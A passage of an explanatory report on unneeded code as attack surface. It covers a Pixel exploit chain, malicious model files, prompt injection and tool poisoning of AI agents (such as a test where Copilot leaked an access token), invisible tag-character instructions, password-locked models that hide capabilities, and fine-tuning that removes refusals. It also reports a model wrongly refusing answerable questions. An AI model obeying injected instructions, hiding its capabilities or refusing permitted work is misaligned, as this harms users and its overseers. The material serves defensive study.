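A program gives BigWave a job and waits up to 16 seconds for the result. If earlier jobs cause a delay, the wait can end just as the driver starts work. Project Zero (2026) found that if the program then closed its connection, the driver released the memory holding the job's details while part of the driver was still using it. An attacker could fill that memory with new data, including an address where the driver would write 2,144 bytes. The researchers used this to take over the kernel. In their demonstration, the phone took a photograph and sent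 it to another computer.

Like the Dolby flaw, the BigWave flaw was quick to find. It took less than a day, though the researchers had first spent about four weeks writing a tool for analysing drivers. Exploiting the two flaws took 11 person-weeks. The researchers found three bugs in a couple of hours with BigWave's code. One had been reported in February 2024 but was still unfixed in June 2025, although the fix only required swapping two lines.

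#### 139 days to the first patch

Project Zero reported the Dolby flaw on June 26, 2025.

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| September 18, 2025 | ChromeOS, Google's laptop system, receives the first fixes | 84 |
| October 8, 2025 | The Pixel team receives Dolby's fix, by its own account | 104 |
| October 15, 2025 | Project Zero publishes the flaw | 111 |
| November 12, 2025 | Samsung issues the first patch for an Android phone | 139 |
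| January 5, 2026 | Google patches the Pixel | 193 |

Pixel owners were therefore exposed to a published flaw for 82 days. Project Zero blames part of the delay on Dolby's advisory, which suggested that an attacker would have to combine the flaw with others. An attacker would need other flaws to take over the whole phone, but the Dolby flaw alone was enough to run code in the decoding process.

Android rated the decoder flaw "Moderate" because the decoder runs in a sandbox, while Samsung rated it "Critical". The BigWave flaw was also first rated "Moderate", apparently because an attacker had to control a process such as a decoder first. Each "Moderate" rating depended on the other barrier holding, but the attack got through both. Android has since changed its rules so that flaws like the decoder's count as critical.

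The repair took even longer because Dolby's decoder is not part of Android itself. Google can update some parts of Android directly through its app store, but owners have to wait for the phone maker, and sometimes the mobile carrier, to deliver a fix for the decoder.

#### Why the attack failed on Apple devices

Macs and iPhones contain the same decoder, but Project Zero had not managed to exploit the flaw on them. Apple's version was compiled with an option that checks each write to a block of memory and stops the decoder from writing past the end. Project Zero suggests that Dolby consider this kind of protection on every platform. Memory tagging, which is off on most Pixels, would not have been a substitute.

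Project Zero also proposes excluding the Dolby decoder and other rarely used decoders from automatic processing. The phone could still play films. If a message arrived in a Dolby format, the owner would have to open it before the phone decoded it, and would lose only the automatic transcript. Unlike removing the decoder, this has almost no drawbacks, and it would protect owners against undiscovered flaws in rare decoders.

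#### The Pixel 10

In a May 2026 follow-up on the Pixel 10, Project Zero (2026) reports that the Dolby part of the attack needed mostly new memory locations and still worked only on phones without the January patch. The Pixel 10 had different video hardware, so the BigWave driver was gone, but the same developers had written a driver for the new hardware.

Two researchers found a serious flaw in the new driver after two hours. The driver lets a program access the video hardware's registers through a range of memory addresses, but it did not check the size of that range, so a program could ask for one large enough to include the kernel. Five lines of code were enough to read and change the kernel's memory, and the full exploit took less than a day to write.

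Google patched this flaw 71 days after the report, the first time an Android driver bug reported by this researcher had been fixed within 90 days. The hardware change had removed one flawed driver but introduced another, so the benefit of removing a component depends on what replaces it.

### Unused code in the software that runs models

The programs that run AI models also contain a lot of code their owners don't use. Most developers build models with one of two *frameworks*, PyTorch or TensorFlow, which are large libraries of ready-made functions. They often install the framework in a container that includes everything it depends on. An owner who only needs a finished model to answer requests may also get the code for training new ones.

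Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable*, measured the excess in 15 such containers, with software from 2020 to 2022. They ran one task in each container, such as training an image classifier, recorded which files the task opened, and deleted the rest. They compared the results before and after in detail for three containers, and the accuracy was the same.

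Between 36% and 80% of each container's size was unnecessary, and in 13 of the 15 containers the share was more than half. In several containers, the task used less than 1% of a 1.55-gigabyte Nvidia library for neural networks.

#### What happened to the known vulnerabilities

The researchers scanned each container for known vulnerabilities before debloating it, then checked whether the files linked to each vulnerability remained afterwards. A second scan could have missed software that was still there, because scanners identify software partly from lists of installed packages, which debloating may delete.

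Deleting the unused files removed between 66% and 99% of the known vulnerabilities, depending on the container. This is the study's best-known result, but the most serious vulnerabilities fell much less. Adding up the counts for all 15 containers gives these totals:

| Severity | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| All levels, including lower ones | 19,977 | 4,713 | 76% |

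Several containers were built from the same package, so the totals count some vulnerabilities more than once. But the pattern also appears in single containers. In one that trained a language model, the number of vulnerabilities fell from 1,612 to 425, but the number of critical ones fell only from 13 to 12.

The amount of data deleted did not predict how many vulnerabilities were removed. In one container, deleting 53% of the data removed 879 of 887 vulnerabilities. More than half of the 887 were in one small package, linux-libc-dev, which contains descriptions of the Linux kernel for compiling software, not a running kernel. Containers use the host machine's kernel, so deleting the package greatly reduced the vulnerability count but made the container hardly any safer.

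Most of the vulnerabilities were in general-purpose packages like this one, although machine-learning packages took up most of the space. Zhang and colleagues ask whether machine-learning packages are safer or whether fewer people have looked for flaws in them. The count doesn't show which is true, because it includes only reported flaws.

Results also depend on the choice of scanner. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), which looks at containers of all kinds, cites a comparison of scanners on 44 containers. The overlap between two scanners' findings ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, where 1 means identical lists. Zhang and colleagues got similar totals from the two scanners they used, but the lists behind those totals may still differ.

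An outsider often cannot reach a file that no running program opens, so the 66% to 99% range better measures how much less software the owner has to patch than how many attacks debloating would prevent.

#### Code for other people's hardware

Deleting whole files leaves a large library in place even if the task uses only a small part of it. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) therefore recorded which library functions each of ten tasks used in PyTorch, TensorFlow and two programs for running language models, then removed the rest. Up to 72% of the CPU code and 75% of the GPU code was unnecessary.

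AI frameworks run most of their calculations on graphics processors, and each generation of processor needs its own version of the code. One PyTorch library contained versions for six generations, so a machine with one kind of graphics processor needed only one of them. More than 80% of the pieces of graphics code that the researchers removed were for generations other than the machine's own. Like a driver for a missing network card, this code can't run on that machine and probably adds little risk.

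Unused CPU code is more relevant to security, because the processor could run it if something called it. In PyTorch's main GPU library, each task used less than 10% of the CPU functions. Different tasks used mostly the same functions, even when one ran a small image model and another a language model.

The reduced libraries gave essentially the same results as the originals, while using up to 75% less ordinary memory and finishing up to 45% faster, mainly because there was less code to load. These results are much better than those of most tools that Brown and colleagues tested, probably because a machine-learning task, like a drone's mission, is repetitive. But the researchers checked each library only with the task they had used to decide what to keep, so it might still fail on unusual input.

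### Model files that can run code

A model file from an unknown source can trigger framework code that would otherwise go unused. Developers often download trained models from sites such as Hugging Face because training a large one is expensive. A trained model consists mostly of *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. Several common file formats can also store instructions, although storing parameters doesn't require them.

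The best-known example is *pickle*, Python's built-in way of saving data, which PyTorch has long used. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. Some steps call a function by name, which lets pickle restore complicated objects as well as lists of numbers. An attacker can add a step that calls a function for running commands, and Python will carry it out when the victim loads the file. The security company Rapid7 notes that researchers have found malicious pickle files that were disguised as models and installed attack tools.

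A scanner can look for suspicious steps in a file, but harmless files contain function calls too. *Malice in Chains* (Janus, 2024) shows the output of a scanner run on a model with an added command. The scanner flagged the command, but it also warned that PyTorch's ordinary functions for rebuilding parameters were unsafe.

#### Safer formats and defaults

A more reliable solution is a format that cannot store instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Older models still have to be converted, and a program that converts a pickle file may have to load it first. Janus described an attack on Hugging Face's conversion service, so part of the danger had moved from the user's computer to the service.

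PyTorch's developers kept pickle but restricted it. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default accepted only a limited set of functions when it loads a file. Users of earlier versions could turn on the same restriction, as safety advice recommended, but a flaw published in April 2025 (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file get around it. Those users remained exposed until they updated to version 2.6, which fixed the flaw.

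Keras, a simpler interface to TensorFlow and other frameworks, had a similar problem. A Keras model can include a *Lambda layer*, which runs any Python function the model's author chose. Keras added a "safe mode" that blocks such functions from loading. According to *Hacking the AI*, in the newsletter afteractionintel, safe mode worked only for the newer .keras format. If someone loaded a file in the older .h5 format with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without a warning and ran the code (CVE-2025-9905).

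The security company Oligo called the bypass of Keras's safe mode a downgrade attack, though it was easier than FREAK or Logjam because the attacker only had to save the model in the old format. According to the newsletter, another company, JFrog, found ways to bypass safe mode in the new format too, using Keras's own functions.

#### TensorFlow functions with a second use

TensorFlow's own format, SavedModel, stores a list of TensorFlow operations for the computer to carry out, so TensorFlow's security documentation warns that models are programs. The format does not use pickle and can't store arbitrary Python code. Most of the operations are arithmetic, but some, written for loading data or debugging, can read files or use the network.

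Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for functions that a developer can save inside a model, and used a language model to help work out what each one could do. They found 1,083 such functions and used 20 of them to build four attacks, which they called TensorAbuse. One leaked a file from the victim's computer, one revealed its network address, one ran the attacker's code and one opened remote access. Neither the checks on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub nor a scanner called ModelScan detected any of the attacks.

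Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, did a similar search of version 2.18.0 for the security company Palo Alto Networks. They list functions such as these:

| What the function is for | What a malicious model could do with it |
|---|---|
| Loading records to create a dataset | Read a private file |
| Printing values | Add text to a file |
| Inspecting values while looking for errors | Send data to another computer |
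| Calling a program on another computer | Send stolen data or receive new instructions |

Scanners flag TensorFlow's obvious functions for reading and writing files. They miss the functions in the table because they look for known names and don't analyse what a function can do. As with Log4Shell, each of these functions works as its developers intended.

These functions are available on request, although a finished image classifier doesn't need to print to a file. The attack runs when the victim uses the model, not when they load it, so a test that only opens the file won't reveal it.

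*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a system that monitors what a running model does to the computer. It detected all four TensorAbuse attacks and an abuse of a Keras component that loads a TensorFlow model, which lets a Keras file use TensorFlow's functions. These were known attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect attacks designed to evade it.

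Owners can also limit what an attack could achieve. A model that classifies images usually needs neither the internet nor the owner's private files, so the owner can run it in a sandbox that has access to neither. The malicious functions would still be in the framework, but an attacker couldn't use them to read those files or send data over the internet.

Debloating could remove some of the functions. If an owner reduced TensorFlow to the functions that one trusted model uses, a malicious model that called the debugging function would probably fail. The owner would have to choose the trusted model carefully, because a debloating tool run on a malicious model would keep the functions the attack needs.

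## Tools and settings that an AI agent does not need

An *AI agent* is a program that lets a language model take actions as well as write text. Developers call these actions *tools*, and a tool might read a file, search the web or send an email. An attacker may need only an ordinary sentence to misuse a tool, whereas a malicious model file has to contain a call to the framework function it misuses.

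### How an agent calls a tool

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes the process in Copilot, an AI assistant for the code editor VS Code:

1. The user asks a question. The editor combines it with relevant files and the definitions of all available tools, and sends everything to the model.
2. The model replies with an answer or with a request to call a tool, such as one that fetches a bug report.
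3. The editor runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model gives an answer.

A tool's definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. Many agents get tools from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a separate program, called a server, offer tools. The user typically approves a server once. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) explains that the agent then puts the descriptions of the server's tools into the model's *context*, the text the model works from, on every turn.

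### Why an unneeded tool differs from an unneeded program

An AI agent's model can call any tool it has been given, even one the agent does not need. Its tool calls depend on everything in its context, which may include emails, web pages and bug reports written by strangers. A stranger may therefore be able to trigger an unneeded tool just by writing text that the model reads, whereas starting an unneeded program on someone else's computer usually takes a bug, a password or a careless user.

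In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. VS Code labels the user's question and a tool's output separately, but GitHub explains that the model receives them as a single text. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents can by default call any of their tools at any time, even while an attacker's text is steering them.

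In GitHub's own security test, the tester hid instructions in a bug report and asked Copilot what the report said. Copilot read a secret access token from a file on the computer, then sent it to an outside website through a tool called Simple Browser, without asking the user. The tool was described as a way to test local websites, but it could also open external ones. As with Log4Shell, the attack only had to combine functions that worked as built. VS Code now asks the user before this tool opens a new address.

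A tool's description can affect a model even if the model never calls the tool. In *tool poisoning*, which *MCPTox* (2025) describes, an attacker writes instructions into the description, and the model takes them for part of how the tool works. For example, a weather tool's description could include an instruction to copy a stranger on every email. The model would follow it when using the email tool, without ever running the weather tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports success rates above 70% for attacks in which one tool's description changes how an agent uses another, although each test consisted of only ten attempts.

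#### Harmless descriptions that change the answers

Even an honest description can interfere. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They asked each question once without any tool, and once with a tool on a related subject that could not answer it. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%, but the effect varied greatly between models:

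| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | How often the model called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Llama called the tool in most trials, which probably explains many of its errors. Flash-Lite rarely called it but often refused to answer. It could identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer.

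Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%, but it also made models somewhat less likely to use a tool when they needed it. Two of the six models were hardly affected, and capability did not explain which ones, so newer models may behave differently.

### Invisible text in tool descriptions

A tool's description may contain text that the screen doesn't show, so even a user who reads it carefully before approving the tool can miss part of it. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a set of *tag characters* that correspond to the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks. They were originally meant to mark the language of a passage, but that use is obsolete, and they now serve mainly as hidden parts of a few flag emoji, such as Scotland's. On their own they are invisible. A language model works from the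 characters' numbers, not their appearance, so it can still read them as text.

Rashidi tested eight ways of hiding an attacker's instructions in the data that an MCP server supplies. All eight put the instructions in the model's context, and four got past a simple filter for suspicious wording. Only the version written in tag characters also stayed invisible to the person approving the tools. The results were the same with three independently written server libraries. The test recorded only whether the instructions reached the model, so it doesn't show how often a model would follow them.

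Showing the user a tool's description also offers limited protection, because the server can replace the description after the user has approved it. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed but does not require the agent to ask for approval again.

Some AI vendors remove tag characters before the text reaches the model, while others leave this to the developers who build products on the model, or to users. MCP does not require the approval screen to match what the model receives. Users would struggle to filter out the characters because they cannot see them. A vendor can delete them and lose little beyond those few flags. Rashidi instead proposes that the approval screen show exactly what the model will receive, which would also help against other ways of hiding text.

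### An email assistant that can also send

Suppose a developer builds an assistant to summarize a user's incoming email and connects it to the mailbox with a ready-made extension that can both read and send messages. An attacker then sends the user an email that tells the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. If the model follows these instructions, the extension lets it send the information, even though summarizing email only requires reading it.

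This example comes from OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes lists of the main security risks in software. Its entry covers damaging actions that an AI system takes because of unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. A model's honest mistake therefore counts as well as an attack. OWASP gives three root causes, and the email assistant has all of them:

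- **Excessive functionality.** The extension contains a function for sending, which a summary does not require. The developer could choose an extension that only reads.
- **Excessive permissions.** The assistant's login to the mail service allows it to send. The developer could request read-only access.
- **Excessive autonomy.** The assistant sends messages without asking. The developer could make the owner review each message and press "send".

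Any one of these changes could have stopped the forwarding, but they don't protect equally well. If the extension cannot send, the agent has no sending tool to call when it follows an injected instruction. Read-only access is stronger, because the mail service will reject attempts to send even if the agent finds another route to it, such as a general tool for running commands. Reviewing each message depends on the owner's attention and makes little sense for an assistant that never needs to send anything.

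None of the three makes the assistant immune to prompt injection. An attacker's email could still make it write a false summary. If the assistant can also open web pages, the attacker could tell it to open a web address that contains private information, which would send that information to the site's owner.

Another of OWASP's examples is an extension that developers tried and replaced but left connected to the agent. Knight Capital left Power Peg on its servers in much the same way. OWASP also warns against tools that do more than an agent needs. Under the principle of least functionality, an agent that only has to write a file should have a tool for writing files, not one that runs any command.

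Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It is third on the 2026 list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) says it checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for the new edition. The higher rank suggests the problem has become more pressing, but it doesn't show how many incidents involved unneeded tools, because the entry also covers permissions and autonomy.

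### Do extra tools cause more errors?

Tool definitions take up space in the model's context. Developers measure this in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from the AI company Anthropic in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read any request. That is about 950 tokens per tool:

55,000 ÷ 58 ≈ 948

Anthropic's guidance lists choosing the wrong tool and supplying the wrong inputs as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that models failed to call any tool more often as tool definitions filled more of the context, with the rate rising from 8% to 19%. With 120 tools, one model took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and prepare its inputs.

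But extra tools do not always hurt performance. In *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis, small models did better with only the tools each question required, while large models did better with all 100. The full set may have allowed solutions that the researchers' shorter list ruled out.

*Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on software problems. The models' accuracy did not change significantly when they lost access to a team's chat and planning software, but it fell noticeably when they lost the system's logs. Each model had only 25 attempts with each set of tools, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Removing unneeded tools may therefore not reduce errors for a capable model with a moderate number of tools, and security is a better reason to remove them.

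### Does limiting the tools stop attacks?

The best evidence comes from AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle simulated email, travel bookings, bank accounts and workplace chat while attackers try to misdirect them. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, re-scored published runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 76 of the tasks. Without a defence, 45.7% of attacks succeeded. In one defence, a model first read the user's task and picked the relevant tools, and the agent could use only those. With this defence, 6.5% of attacks succeeded.

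The filter chooses the agent's tools before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote, so injected text cannot influence the choice. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, so the filter did no measurable harm. A detector that looked for injected text let 7.9% of attacks through, but the agent completed only 42.1% of ordinary tasks with it.

An agent limited to tools chosen in advance may lack one that it needs. Shavit's own system wrote a plan for each task, with an average of about four tools out of the 11 to 28 available. At least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the plan left out. A stricter version, which also checked the inputs and the order of the calls, cut attack success to 3.3% but flagged 40% of ordinary tasks as suspicious. Shavit obtained these figures by checking old logs, which shows whether the system would have flagged a harmful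 call but not whether the agent would have found a way around the block.

#### Old agents and new attacks

Newer agents may need this protection less. Shavit tried the same kind of attack on an agent that used GPT-5.2, and it followed none of the 20 injected instructions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true success rate were 14% and the runs were independent, 20 runs would still produce no success about 5% of the time:

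0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Better attacks can also produce very different results. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, with carefully written attacks. On average, 91% succeeded with one agent design and 79% with another. The models and tasks differed from Shavit's, so the studies don't contradict each other. A model that resists one well-known attack may still fail against a better one, but even the most persuasive text can't make an agent use a tool it doesn't have.

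#### Which tools matter more than how many

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested this with a simulated agent that had up to 100 tools. They programmed the agent to obey every injected instruction if it had the required tool. This is a deliberate worst case, so the percentages below do not describe real models.

| Tools the agent could use at each step | Average number of risky tools available | Injected instructions that succeeded |
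|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the words of the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Only those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
| The same, but risky tools only after authorization | 0.18 | 0% |

Filtering tools by how well they matched the words of the request removed about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks. Such a filter will tend to keep the tool for sending email when the request is to summarize email, because the two match closely. An attacker needs only one suitable tool, so removing the others does not help.

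Iyer and Suresh Babu repeated the last two rows with seven real models, and all seven produced the same results, 25% and 0%. The uniform 25% is little evidence of how readily these models obey attackers, because the test forced a model to pick a tool at every step where possible, so a model that could see only a risky tool could not decline. The 0% is more informative, because no model could call a tool that wasn't available. But that result depends on the attacker being unable to influence the authorization. If the text of an email could mark a recipient as confirmed, the agent would regain the sending tool when the attacker wanted it.

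A risky combination of tools can also come from several servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for three kinds of tool that together allow data theft: one that brings in outside text, one that reads private data, and one that sends data over a network. Although 370 servers had at least one such tool, only two had all three kinds. But an agent can connect to several servers at once and combine their tools, so a user who checked each server separately could approve three that seem safe and still give the agent all three kinds.

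An attacker who writes a tool's description can also mislead a filter that relies on it. In *Les Dissonances* (2025), malicious tools posed as helpers, for instance claiming to prepare search queries for a real search tool. In tests with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, this deception usually worked in every attempt. It is therefore safest to connect only servers the user trusts, then limit their tools to those the task needs.

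### The dispute over Perplexity's Comet browser

Agents also have settings and internal interfaces that their owners never use. In 2025, researchers found that text read by a coding assistant could turn on one of its dormant experimental settings, and the vendor patched the flaw (CVE-2025-53773). The same year, two companies argued about an interface in Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI agent.

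In November 2025, the browser security company SquareX published *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*. Browsers normally prevent websites and extensions from running commands on the computer. SquareX found a little-documented interface that let one of Comet's built-in extensions run them. Comet's list of extensions omitted this extension and a second one used for analytics, and users could not disable either.

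Only pages on Perplexity's web domain could communicate with the extensions. To misuse the interface, an attacker would first have had to compromise one of those pages, the user's network connection, an extension or Perplexity's systems. SquareX was concerned that such a break-in could give the attacker control of users' computers.

In its demonstration, SquareX installed a malicious extension that impersonated the analytics one, and used it to run ransomware. Perplexity called this "fake security research", according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. Perplexity pointed out that a person had switched on the browser's developer mode and installed the extension by hand. SquareX replied that it had chosen this method to show what the interface allowed without breaking into Perplexity. It added that other routes, which its demonstration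 did not use, would require less help from the user.

The companies also disagreed about consent. Perplexity told Help Net Security (*Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*) that users set up local tools themselves, specify the command to run and confirm any further commands. SquareX said it had not installed any local tools and had never seen a permission request, and that other researchers had reproduced the attack. Both accounts could be true if Comet asked for consent during normal setup but not when an extension used the interface directly.

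SquareX said it sent Perplexity a bug report on November 4 and received no answer before it published the finding on November 19. Perplexity said it could not open the report and that SquareX did not respond when it asked for access.

After the publication, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update. It said this was a precaution because the publicity might encourage people to try new attacks, so the change is not an admission that SquareX was right. The AI Agent Index's entry on Comet mentions the scrutiny of the interface but lists no third-party security testing of the browser.

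Perplexity reasonably objected that the demonstration did not show how a remote attacker would get in. SquareX's case is stronger on what more an attacker could have done with the interface after breaking in, which was also the main issue with the ESP32's debug commands. SquareX had asked Perplexity to disable the interface, tell users about it and let them opt out. Users who never ran local tools would have lost little by opting out, and they would not have had to decide which company to believe.

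## Capabilities that an AI model has but does not show

A developer can list an agent's tools and remove one, but there is no similar list of abilities for the model that calls them. The model uses the same billions of parameters to translate, write code and explain how a virus spreads, and these abilities don't have separate switches.

A model can have a *latent capability*, something it can do but doesn't in ordinary use, because of its training or because nobody has asked for it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English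 dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

Developers who don't want a model to help with something dangerous, such as biological weapons, have three main options:

| What the developer does | Nearest software counterpart | What an outsider must do to get the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model to refuse | Disabling a feature | Undo the refusal |
| Trains the model to forget | Trying to remove a feature | Bring back whatever the training left behind |
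| Keeps the material out of the training data | Never building the feature | Teach the model from the beginning |

Outsiders can attempt any of these if the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. They can then *fine-tune* it, or train it further on examples they choose. Each training *step* adjusts the parameters slightly.

### Trained to refuse

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that outsiders could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often within a few dozen.

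Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken the safeguard, so an outside company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken it by accident.

#### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to know whether developers who test a model for dangerous capabilities could find one that the model did not display. Few natural cases were known, so they created their own. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt included a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. These locked models therefore seemed poor at programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions unless the prompt included the password.

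The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn less from a single letter than from a complete solution. Examples from one subject often unlocked other subjects, even those with a different password.

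Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples. When the researchers could only mark the model's own answers right or wrong, they recovered most of the programming ability but much less of the mathematics. The locked model imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it almost never produced a correct solution for them to reward.

The researchers had added the lock to a finished model, so it may have been superficial. To test this, they also trained very small models with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, but still only a small number.

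These experiments show that a model can have a capability that ordinary tests miss and that takes little effort to restore. They are a poor guide to how much effort this would take in a current model, because the models tested were small, the researchers had specially trained them to do the hidden tasks well, and nobody had tried to make the lock resist fine-tuning.

### Trained to forget

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. One common method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, warns that this can badly damage the model's general ability. Other methods leave the parameters unchanged and intervene while the model is answering. They preserve general ability but may suppress the output without removing the knowledge.

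A model that no longer answers a question may still contain the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for this. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. The dates of other events, for example, can't be used to work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, so if the retrained model gets such dates right again, the unlearning must have hidden them instead of removing them.

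In each test, the researchers retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and considered only cases where performance on other material fell by at most 5%. With every method, the retrained model recovered at least 88% of its earlier accuracy on knowledge from its original training.

This doesn't quite mean that 88% of the facts were still there, because a model can guess some answers. Suppose that each question has four options and that the original model answered 70% correctly, a figure invented for this example. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the share of the model's advantage over guessing that came back is:

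(0.88 × 70 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) ≈ 81%

Most of the knowledge had survived by either measure, so an owner who relied on such a method would be treating disabled knowledge as if it had been deleted.

### Never taught

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which they learn from huge amounts of text. Developers can therefore filter dangerous material out of that text before training starts.

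O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons, using harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the most dangerous kind. The stricter version of their filter removed every document flagged by a word list, which was 8% to 9% of the total. In a second version, a small model checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. This two-stage filter needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

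The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The standard multiple-choice test was an unreliable measure of what the models had learned, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

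#### How much retraining the filtered models resisted

The researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of it as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. One of these safeguards, *circuit breaking*, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid it, but the filtered models learned nothing about the missing subject from that text.

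In absolute terms, 305 million tokens is not much. It is about one token for every 1,800 in the original training:

550,000,000,000 ÷ 305,000,000 ≈ 1,800

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and add that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The collection they used, together with similar collections and tests for other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

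However, an attacker who has that material could start from a different model, just as the intruders could have brought their own tools. Filtering one open-weight model achieves little if an equally capable unfiltered one is available.

#### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer with each one. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

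The paper points out that a person with access to the passage could read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply for the paper's own test, because the test used questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the passage. The test doesn't show how much a filtered model could help a novice with material the novice cannot understand.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

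#### Follow-ups in 2026

The models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading ones, and filtering may not work as well at larger sizes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. This is encouraging, but the leading models are far larger than any they studied.

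In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on text filtered to remove an unwanted subject, in this case medicine, and regularly interrupted the training to make the model worse at predicting text on that subject. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to make this model match an unfiltered one as they needed for a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved with model size.

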